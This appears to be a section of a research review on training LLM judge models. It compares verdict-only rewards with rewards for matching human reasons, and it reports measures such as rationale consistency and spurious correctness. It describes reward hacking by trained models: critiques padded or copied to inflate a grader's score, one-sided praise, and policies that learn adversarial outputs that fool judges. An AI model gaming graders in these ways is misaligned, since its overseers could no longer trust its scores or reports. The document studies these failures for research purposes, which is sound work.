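None of these experiments included a correctness check in the reward. They used the soft score alone or with a likelihood term or a KL penalty, neither of which tests whether the output is true. The fitted coefficients and the positions of the peaks therefore don't apply to a mixed reward. With a check added, accuracy might hold up while the explanations improved and then got worse, or it might stall because optimisation went mostly toward the explanations, and the curves don't show which would happen. None of the experiments fitted a curve for similarity to reference reasoning, which developers now use as a reward for current models.

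One result cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is closer to this report's subject because it measured explanations and task performance separately. Wahi (2026) searched for better prompts instead of training a model. One prompt change raised the rationales' agreement with the reference from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the reference's vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

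The early summarisation experiments are most relevant to questions the policy already answers reliably. When every rollout in a GRPO group is correct, only the soft score can differ between rollouts, whether or not it is gated on correctness, so the policy trains on that score alone, as the summarisation models did.

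## Judge models trained on the verdict alone: right choices for wrong reasons

Judge models are usually trained with a correctness check and no soft score, the reverse of the early summarisers. A judge model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique of them, and ends with a verdict on which is better. Developers use judge models to train other models on tasks that have no answer key, such as creative writing or general advice. To train the judge itself, they commonly use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a human label and 0 if it doesn't. Because this reward ignores the critique, judge models show what happens to explanations when only the verdict is rewarded, which is the main argument for adding a soft score.

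### Why a correct verdict says little about the reasons

Under this reward, every rollout with the right verdict gets the same score, as *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose six of eight rollouts for one comparison pick the right response. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two −1.73. One of the six may cite a factual error in the losing response, and another may cite the winner's bullet points. Training reinforces both critiques equally because GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it.

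This would do little harm if bad critiques rarely led to right verdicts, but with only two possible verdicts they often do. Let $q$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge finds the difference that matters, and assume that it then always gives the right verdict. Let $g$ be its chance of being right the rest of the time. The share of correct verdicts that have unsound reasons is then

$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{q+(1-q)\,g}.$$

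If a judge comparing two answers finds the real difference half the time and guesses otherwise, a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. The share would be 20% for a question with four options, and 1% for a mathematics problem where a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

A judge can also do better than a coin toss without reading carefully. Chen and colleagues note that superficial cues such as length and formatting can predict the human label. A judge that relies on them might have $g = 0.7$. It would then need to find the real difference in only 17% of comparisons to reach 75% accuracy, and 78% of its correct verdicts would be unsound. The coin-tossing judge has the same accuracy, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two. Training can raise accuracy by increasing either $q$ or $g$, and a preference for longer responses is probably much easier to learn than checking code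 or counting characters.

### Mathematics compared with judging

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach the right result through bad reasoning. They tested a range of models on mathematics problems and on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators compare two responses and write their reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' mathematical solutions with reference solutions, and the models' critiques of the responses with the human ones.

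In mathematics, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare for every model, but in judging, correct verdicts often came with flawed critiques. This happened in 44% of the correct verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter judge RM-R1, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques too.

In one example, the judge model correctly picks the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but its explanation is that both are factually correct and the chosen one is better structured. The human annotator picked the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

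"Flawed" is a fairly strict label. The grader extracts the core arguments from the annotator's and the judge's critiques and calculates F1, the balanced average of precision and recall. The judge's critique counts as sound only if F1 is above 0.5. If each critique gives two core arguments and they share one, F1 is 0.5 and the judge's critique fails, even though it contains a good reason. There can also be several defensible reasons for preferring a response, which probably explains part of the gap with mathematics. Still, the method agreed with hand labels on 92% of a small set of 49 critiques. When Gemini assessed the critiques without seeing the human ones, it agreed on only 73%.

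Developers who train models on mathematics know about this problem and often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues observe that neither fix is possible for judging, because the task is to choose between two responses.

### Two ways to measure the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a measure called rationale consistency. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into points that each make one specific criticism. They kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. The judge being tested lists five reasons and gives its verdict. A second language model then scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 for no match or a vague one to 1 for a full match.

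The matching is one to one, so each reason can count for at most one human point and each point for at most one reason. If $S_k$ is the highest total score that such a matching can reach on comparison $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human points, rationale consistency over $N$ comparisons is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

The one-to-one rule prevents a judge from scoring well with a single broad remark. Suppose a comparison has four human points, and the judge's only relevant reason is "Response B follows the instructions better", which half-matches all four. Without the rule, the judge would get 0.5 for each point and score 0.5 overall. The rule lets the reason count towards only one point, so the score falls to 0.125.

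The scores depend very little on which model does the matching. Replacing that model with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results for the judges tested ($R^2 = 0.983$). The best of the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues evaluated scored only about 0.4.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask a simpler question about each correct verdict. A grading model picks out the decisive factors in a reference critique and checks whether the judge named them, with a yes or no as the result. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

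$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts whose reasons fail}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

They also report a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons pass. It equals accuracy times $(1 - \text{S-Corr})$.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3 it merged comments from several annotators, but the other two benchmarks had only preference labels, so it had to come up with reasons that fit a known answer. Gemini 3 Pro also did the grading, so it is unsurprising that its own rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was the lowest of any model, at 5.6%. The rates for other models are more informative. In a check on 53 cases, its grades agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90).

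The two measures can differ widely for the same judge because they cover different things. Rationale consistency gives partial credit for every human point, including minor ones, and includes wrong verdicts. Spurious correctness covers only correct verdicts and concerns only the factors that decided the comparison.

### The same verdict from o3 and o3-mini

Wang, Liu and colleagues illustrate their measure with two OpenAI models. A user asks for powerful advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options under a heading that describes them as shorter than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and their comments can be summarised in four points.

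| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, "Tips" | found | missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | found | missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |

Both models chose B, so a verdict-only reward would give both a reward of 1. Rationale consistency was 0.75 for o3 and 0 for o3-mini. In its rationale, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, clear labels and mention of the character limit, but it never checked whether either response kept to the limit. A's first slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, so a judge has to count characters to find the fault.

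This case was hand-picked, but results across the benchmark show the same pattern. The verdict accuracy of o3-mini was about the same as that of o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", an unfortunate name because in AI safety the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training because it has some other goal and expects good behaviour to serve it. Here it means only that a judge is right for the wrong reasons. Nothing in the experiments suggests o3-mini had a hidden goal or was trying to mislead anyone.

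Both measures assess the reasons a judge gives, not what produced its verdict. A written critique can justify a choice after the fact, a problem for which Wang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research. For example, a judge might have detected the missing product name and then written about emoji. A verdict-only reward does not reward a judge for giving its real reasons.

### How the reasons change during training

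The results above don't show that verdict-only training makes reasons worse, because a judge can start out with poor reasons. To test that, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model, one of Alibaba's open models, on HelpSteer3 with the verdict reward alone. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The verdict reward rose almost exactly as it did in a second run that also rewarded the reasons, so a developer could not have seen the decline in the verdict-only training curve.

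DeepSeek-R1 then labelled the flaws in each reason. One-sided praise, where a reason praises one response without comparing it with the other, changed the most, rising from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Claims too vague to check and reasons that concerned only style also became more common.

Praise rose sharply, but the number of matched points fell only modestly. With 4.4 human points per comparison, a fall from 0.251 to 0.211 means the judge matched about 0.9 of them instead of about 1.1. Most of the reasons that praise replaced probably hadn't matched any human point either.

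The two results also overlap because GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when it prepared the human points, so a reason phrased as praise can hardly match. In one comparison of two lists of fighting moves for a game character, the untrained judge got credit for noticing that one response had no section on unique abilities. After verdict-only training, the judge phrased nearly the same observation as praise, writing that the other response included all the required sections, and got no credit. The wording of the points can't explain the whole decline, however, because the score fell more in creative writing, where the reference points include strengths as well as faults.

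Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar style in their verdict-only judge. Its critiques contained 1,633 distinct adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a judge also rewarded for agreeing with human critiques. The verdict-only judge used "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, and "incorrect" and "unrelated" less often. Because both judges had been trained, the comparison doesn't show how much either had changed from its starting point.

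Lai and colleagues did measure judges before and after verdict-only training, at two sizes and on three benchmarks.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 |
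| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge got clearly worse. Its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points, while its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark. The smaller judge barely changed, except that its reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose enough to raise the share of comparisons with both a right verdict and sound reasons from 62.4% to 66.1%.

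Verdict-only training therefore doesn't always make reasons worse. The larger judge started with better reasons than the smaller one on all three benchmarks and finished at about the same level, so the smaller judge's reasons may have had less room to get worse. With only one trained judge of each size, chance could also account for some of the difference.

### Do bad reasons make a worse policy?

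Worse critiques are a loss to anyone who reads them. It is less clear whether they also harm a policy that learns from the judge, because the policy usually doesn't receive them. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed reference response, and the policy received only the resulting reward, which was +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not.

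Bad reasons could still matter as a sign that the judge can be gamed. If a judge favours an advertisement because a heading labels it as under 100 characters, a policy can win the verdict by adding the heading and ignoring the limit. Such a judge may do well on a benchmark, where slogans labelled as short usually are short, but fail once a policy starts to optimise against it, as Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did.

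Lai and colleagues tested the idea with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, with rewards for the verdict alone. Qwen3-14B is a smaller general-purpose model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | S-Corr, RRM-32B | S-Corr, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
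| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Two copies of Qwen3-8B were trained with the same prompts and settings, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the other copy's average score on the same tests collapsed.

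The experiment shows that verdict accuracy on these benchmarks is not enough to choose a judge, but it can't establish that the bad reasons caused the collapse. The two judges also differ in size and training history, and RRM-32B could have learned preferences in training that misled the policy, whether or not they appeared in its critiques. Lai and colleagues write in their introduction that high spurious correctness rates "directly drive policy degeneration", but a comparison of two judges can't support that claim. A more direct test would check whether the collapsed policy's responses had become full of the features that RRM-32B praised in its critiques.

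They also report correlations across seven judges, including the ones they trained. The average performance of the resulting policies correlated with the fidelity score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, and with plain accuracy at only 0.22 to 0.38. RRM-32B strongly affects that contrast. Without it, correlations recalculated from the published averages are 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score still correlates more strongly, but six judges are too few to be confident about a gap of that size.

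The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the same paper points slightly the other way. Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse on every benchmark, yet the policy trained with that judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B. The judge's small gain in verdict accuracy may have made up for its worse reasons, or the reasons may not have mattered much at this level.

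*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a near tie. A policy trained with a verdict-only judge scored 19.2 on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and one trained with a judge also rewarded for rationale consistency scored 18.9. However, the second judge could learn only from comparisons that came with human critiques, so it had 12,000 training examples while the verdict-only judge had 60,000. In other experiments, judges rewarded for their reasons did train better policies, but their verdicts usually became more accurate too, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reasons alone.

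*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that write the critique first, write the verdict first, or give only a verdict. Putting the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so in those 12 settings the judge did not use the critique to reach its verdict. The paper suggests that writing an inaccurate critique first can mislead a weaker judge.

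There is better evidence that reasons matter while the judge is learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a strong "gold" judge in place of human preferences, much as Gao and colleagues' experiment did. Policies trained with judges that reason before answering did well by the gold judge's standards, but only if those judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Even then, the policies succeeded by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also fooled other strong judges and scored well on Arena-Hard, so the judges were still not safe to optimise against.

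## Judge models also rewarded for matching human reasons

A judge model can pick the right response for poor reasons, and the natural remedy is to reward the reasons too. In 2026, four research groups added a soft score for how well the judge's critique agrees with reference reasons for the same comparison. Each group also trained a judge on the verdict alone, so their experiments provide some of the best evidence on what a soft score contributes to a mixed reward. They also show several ways a judge can game such a score.

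### Four rewards for verdicts and reasons

All four rewards are gated, so a critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong. They differ in how much they reward a correct verdict with weak reasons. In the formulas below, $c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who call their method RM-NLHF, pay a full point for the right verdict and a bonus for the critique:

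$$R = c\,(1 + \lambda\, b).$$

The indicator $b$ is 1 if the judge's core arguments agree with the annotator's at an F1 above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. (Output in the wrong format earns −1.)

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict by average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more credit for good items near the top of a list:

$$R = c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

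Here $n$ is the number of points the annotators made, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match.

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a grading model confirms that the judge named the decisive factors. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

In RightDiff, Chen and colleagues multiply the verdict by the share of the reference evidence that the judge found:

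$$R = c\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^*} s_{ij}.$$

The reference contains $K$ items, and $s_{ij}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the judge's claim $i$ matches item $j$. The sum runs over $\sigma^*$, the best one-to-one matching of claims to items. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count.

In the earlier comparison of two advertisements, the annotators made four points. The table shows the reward for three critiques that each give five reasons and reach the right verdict. These rewards hold if every match is complete, all the points are core arguments, and R-Align's grader accepts only the best critique.

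| Judge's reasons | RM-NLHF | Average precision | R-Align | RightDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None matches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the third matches | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The first three match | 1 + λ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

A critique like o3-mini's, which matched no human point, would receive a reward of 1 from RM-NLHF, at least half of the maximum for any $\lambda$. The other three rewards would give it 0.

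GRPO turns this into a difference in what the judge learns. Suppose that two of eight rollouts have the wrong verdict, four have the right verdict with no matching reasons, and two have the right verdict with the best critique in the table. With $\lambda = 0.5$, RM-NLHF gives the four unsound rollouts an advantage of +0.23, so training still makes them slightly more likely. Each of the other rewards would give them −0.58, the same as the rollouts with the wrong verdict. (Lai and colleagues actually trained with PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group.)

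The stricter rewards provide less training signal when good reasons are rare. If none of the eight rollouts in a group matches any reference reason, every reward is zero and the judge learns nothing from the comparison, not even which response was better. It would still learn that under RM-NLHF. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by first fine-tuning their judge on 50,000 worked examples. For reinforcement learning, they used only comparisons that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

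### Floods of critiques, then copies of one

Before training, Wang, Wang and colleagues used their 49 hand-labelled critiques to test several scoring methods. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, recall, the share of all the annotator's points that the judge also made, was the most accurate. It agreed with the hand labels on 46 critiques, and F1 on core arguments agreed on 45.

They first trained on recall, and the judge learned to write too many critiques. The training reward rose while the benchmark results fell. An extra critique can never lower recall, and it raises recall whenever it happens to match something. The 49 examples could not show this problem because the judge that wrote them was not rewarded for adding critiques. Testing a score on existing outputs shows how well it sorts them, but not what a model will write when trained to raise it. The test was also too small to separate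 the leading candidates, since recall came out ahead of F1 because of a single critique.

Some other measures give much less reward for padding. Suppose an annotator made four points. One judge gives four reasons, and the first two match. Another gives twenty, and the first, second and tenth match.

| Measure | Four reasons | Twenty reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
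| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Recall over the first four reasons | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only F1 penalises the longer list. Average precision still rewards it slightly, because an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the score and a matched one raises it a little. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited judges to a fixed number of reasons in evaluation but not in training, so their reward gives the judge a small incentive to pad its list. They don't report that their judge did so.

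Wang, Wang and colleagues switched to F1 on core arguments, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the grader. This combination agreed with the hand labels on 42 of the 49 critiques. When they trained for longer, the judge learned to write the same critique again and again, which made its outputs extremely long. The soft score climbed, but the verdict reward fell.

A correctly calculated F1 would count copies of an argument only once, but here a language model does the counting, and it probably gave some copies separate credit. Suppose the annotator gives two core arguments, and the judge makes one of them along with three irrelevant points. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, which is below the 0.5 threshold for the bonus. If the judge writes the good argument ten times and the grader counts every copy as a match, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, so the critique earns the bonus.

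The fall in the verdict reward is a more serious problem than the repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't say whether this run had the gate, which prevents wrong verdicts from earning the bonus. Even with the gate, the average reward can rise while accuracy falls if more of the correct verdicts earn the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a judge that is right 75% of the time and earns the bonus on 40% of its correct verdicts has an average reward of $0.75 \times 1.4 = 1.05$. A judge that is right only 56% of the time but earns the bonus on 90% of its correct verdicts has a slightly higher average reward of $0.56 \times 1.9 \approx 1.06$.

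To fix this, they changed the grader's instructions so that it first checks whether the critique makes the same point several times, and returns a score of zero if it does. This deals with the exploit they saw, at least when the grader detects the repetition, which would be harder if the judge reworded its point each time.

### Limits on padding and vague claims

Chen and colleagues designed their reward with padding and vagueness in mind. Their judge works in four stages. It lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion, and gives a verdict. Each difference and criterion counts as a claim, and a grading model compares each claim with the reference evidence.

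Only the first $K$ claims count, so if the reference has six items and the judge makes thirty claims, the last twenty-four add nothing to the reward. Padding can even reduce the reward, because filler near the top displaces good claims. The one-to-one rule blocks vague claims, as it does in rationale consistency. The grader is also instructed to give no credit to claims that misdescribe the responses, which should discourage invented evidence.

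To test the design, Chen and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge with different rewards. All the judges had the same fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The table gives their verdict accuracy on RewardBench, a general preference benchmark, and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can recognise subtle errors in polished writing.

| Reward | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Differences listed |
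|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned judge) | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict plus evidence (additive) | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Gated, no budget | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Gated, no one-to-one rule | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full RightDiff reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Removing the budget more than doubled the length of the list. The judge's instructions allow at most six differences, and without a budget the average list exceeded that limit. The reward for extra matches evidently outweighed the instruction in the prompt. The padding lowered accuracy by less than one point on either benchmark, and spurious correctness rose by only 1.7 points. That increase may understate the problem, since a longer list is more likely to contain the decisive evidence somewhere.

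Without the one-to-one rule, the list stayed about the same length, but spurious correctness nearly doubled. A developer who only watched for long outputs would have missed this failure, which also reduced accuracy slightly more than padding did.

Most of the differences between the trained judges' RewardBench scores are too small to interpret, because with about 3,000 comparisons each score has a sampling error of around 0.6 points. The differences in spurious correctness are much larger, and they suggest that both constraints are worth having, especially since they take little effort to add.

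### When there are no human critiques

All four rewards need reference reasons, but most preference datasets record only which response people preferred. Of the 164,062 comparisons that Wang, Wang and colleagues used for their main judges, 36,255 came from HelpSteer3 and had human critiques. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded the judge's critiques where they had human ones to compare against, and only its verdicts elsewhere. This did worse than ignoring the critiques, and they attribute the result to conflicting rewards.

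They therefore trained a second model, which they call MetaRM, to predict what a critique would have earned. It starts from the same base model as the judge, but its last layer outputs a single number. If $M$ is its prediction and $R$ is the RM-NLHF reward calculated from a human critique, training minimises $(M - R)^2$. On a comparison without a human critique, a correct verdict then earns

$$1 + \max(0,\; M - 1),$$

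and a wrong one earns 0 as before.

A learned grader of this kind goes out of date because it first learns from the untrained judge's critiques, and training then changes how the judge writes. When Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the grader fixed, its agreement with the F1 scores fell steadily during training. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models failed in the same way.

The remedy is to update the grader alongside the judge. At each training step, the judge writes new critiques for a set of comparisons, some of which also have human critiques. The system scores the judge's critiques for those comparisons and updates the grader on the scores. The updated grader then scores the remaining critiques, and the system updates the judge last. With this procedure, the grader's accuracy stayed high throughout training.

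The table shows average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks when half of the HelpSteer3 comparisons kept their human critiques. The four versions differ only in the reward used for the half without critiques.

| Reward where there is no human critique | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Verdict and fixed grader | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| Verdict and updated grader | 0.555 | 0.636 |
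| Updated grader alone | 0.558 | 0.614 |

A fixed grader was still better than none, and updating it added slightly less than one point. But heavier updating, with twice as many passes over each batch and a higher learning rate, lowered the Qwen judge's score to 0.541, below the result with a fixed grader.

The last row shows that the correctness check is worth keeping when the label is available, because replacing a known label with a prediction adds risk and gains little. The grader's prediction already includes an estimate of whether the verdict is right, and that estimate was good enough for the Qwen judge. But the Llama judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell to 0.356, compared with 0.520 when the reward also included the check.

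Updating keeps the grader in agreement with the similarity scores, including any mistakes in them, which these results can't show. If copied critiques get inflated F1 scores, the updated grader will learn to reward copies too. The grader's training data and accuracy test both come from HelpSteer3, so its accuracy on the other training data, such as mathematics or safety, is unknown. The extra grading lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one, even with some of the work running in parallel.

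The other way to supply missing reference reasons is to have a strong model write them. Where the training data had only labels, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reasons to fit them, as they did for their benchmarks. The model will usually produce a plausible reason, even if the annotators had a different one or the label is wrong. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be only as good as the human critiques or the model used in their place.

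Chen and colleagues hid the label from their reference model, a large Qwen model, and made it write the evaluation in separate steps. It wrote the criteria from a list of differences between the responses, without seeing the full responses, so that it couldn't easily invent criteria to suit the one it preferred. They then discarded every evaluation that reached the wrong verdict or quoted words that did not appear in the responses. The quotation check removes some fabrications. But filtering by verdict has the same problem as training on verdicts, because the reference model can also choose correctly for poor reasons.

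*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference explanations, arguing that they are costly and don't necessarily show that a rationale supports its verdict. Its method, DECERT, checks whether a rationale is valid and consistent with the verdict. When several sampled judgements reach the same correct verdict, DECERT pairs stronger rationales with weaker ones and trains the judge to prefer the stronger. The paper reports better results than strong baseline judges, along with better rationales.

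Grading without a reference calls for some caution. In the 49-example test, GPT-5 mini agreed with the hand labels on 86% of critiques when it compared their core arguments with the human ones, but on only 49% when it assessed critiques without a human one for comparison. DECERT uses narrower questions than "is this critique accurate?", which may make the task easier, but it still depends on a model identifying a bad reason without having the good one to compare it with.

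### How much the gate adds

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the main parts of RM-NLHF by removing them one at a time. Their results table has an error that affects the conclusion. It lists the full method's average over seven benchmarks as 0.648, but the seven scores in that row average 0.634. The other averages are correct.

| Version of the 7B judge | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
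| Full RM-NLHF | 0.648 | 0.634 |
| Learned grader also trained on comparisons without human critiques | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| No gate | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| No soft score | 0.616 | 0.616 |

The full method still beats the version without the soft score on all seven benchmarks, but the average gain is 1.9 points instead of the 3.2 that the printed figures imply. The gate's benefit shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, and the ungated judge scores higher on two benchmarks. The choice of training data for the learned grader makes almost no difference.

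An ungated soft score therefore produced two-thirds of the improvement over verdict-only training. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested their judges on HelpSteer3.

| Reward | Verdict accuracy (%) | Reference evidence found (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned judge) | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Verdict only | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Verdict plus evidence (additive) | 75.8 | 71.4 | 9.8 |
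| Full RightDiff reward | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

The additive reward beat verdict-only training on all three measures. It achieved about 70% of the full reward's improvement in spurious correctness, but only about a quarter of its improvement in accuracy. On RewardBench it scored 0.3 points below verdict-only training, which is within sampling error.

Summing the terms can easily let a wrong answer with an eloquent explanation outscore a right one, but it did little harm here, probably because these soft scores are closely tied to the verdict. RM-NLHF's grader counts a match only if the judge makes the same point about the same response and takes the same positive or negative stance. A judge that gives the annotator's reasons for preferring B will rarely choose A, and wrong verdicts did almost always come with flawed critiques, so a wrong verdict usually gets little extra reward. An ungated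 sum lacks this protection when the score comes from ROUGE or an embedding, because a sentence can reverse the meaning of the reference and still score 0.9.

The gate also seems to matter more as training continues. The gated and ungated RM-NLHF judges improved together at first, but later the ungated judge's critique score stopped rising or declined. Someone who ran only a short pilot could therefore conclude that the gate is unnecessary. There is little reason to leave it out for a judge model, since it requires nothing extra when the label is already available.

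Wang, Liu and colleagues tried the opposite simplification and rewarded only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. They mention this in a brief note without figures, so it is impossible to tell how often it happened. The result is still useful because it shows that a judge trained to give the right reasons may not reach the right verdict. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so a critique that listed B's strengths received the same reward whether the judge chose A or B. Training on only the verdict or only the critique leaves the other unsupervised.

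### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Judges trained with a soft score give much better reasons by the measures their designers use. Compared with verdict-only training, R-Align lowered spurious correctness by 4 to 13 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge and by 14 to 19 points for a 14-billion-parameter judge, depending on the benchmark. Verdict accuracy changed by less than one point in five of the six comparisons.

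However, these measures closely resemble the training reward. In R-Align, the reference reasons for training and testing came from the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, and Lai and colleagues chose the training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, because its grades agreed best with Gemini's. RightDiff's HelpSteer3 test similarly uses model-written evidence in the format the judge had learned to produce. A judge can improve on such tests partly by learning what kinds of reasons the references tend to contain.

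The mixed reward used by Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the share of reasons that were one-sided praise to 0.05%, compared with 62% after verdict-only training. But the reference points for training listed only faults, so praise could hardly be rewarded. The drop shows that the judge adapted to the reward, and it would probably have happened whether or not the judge compared the responses more carefully.

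The improvement was much smaller outside the training data. Rationale consistency rose by 12.1 points over the untrained judge on HelpSteer3, the source of the training comparisons, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, where different annotators had written the reference points. The judge trained with the mixed reward had a larger lead over the one trained only on verdicts, 16.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 8.5 on creative writing, because verdict-only training had made the reasons worse. Outside the training data, the soft score therefore mainly prevented a decline.

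Verdict accuracy on new benchmarks is a more independent measure because it doesn't depend on reference reasons. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons involving knowledge and reasoning, the mixed reward raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for one judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for another. The gains on RM-Bench were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Rewarding the reasons seems to have taught these judges to find more of the real differences between responses, as the designers hoped.

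The most useful test is whether training with the judge produces a better policy. Three of the groups compared policies trained with the two kinds of judge.

| Study | Test of the policy | Verdict-only judge | Judge also rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard v2, head-to-head wins (%) | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts (%) | 19.1 | 21.2 |
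| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (%) | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |

All five comparisons favour the soft score. The confidence intervals overlap for the hard prompts but are far apart for creative writing. In the head-to-head comparison, the lead ranged from 5.5 points when Qwen3-Max-Thinking chose the winners to 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro did. The policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge wrote shorter responses than its competitor, so length doesn't explain its lead. Chen and colleagues also trained policies with RightDiff, and these did slightly better than policies trained with other reward models. That test didn't include a verdict-only version of their judge, so it doesn't isolate the soft score's effect.

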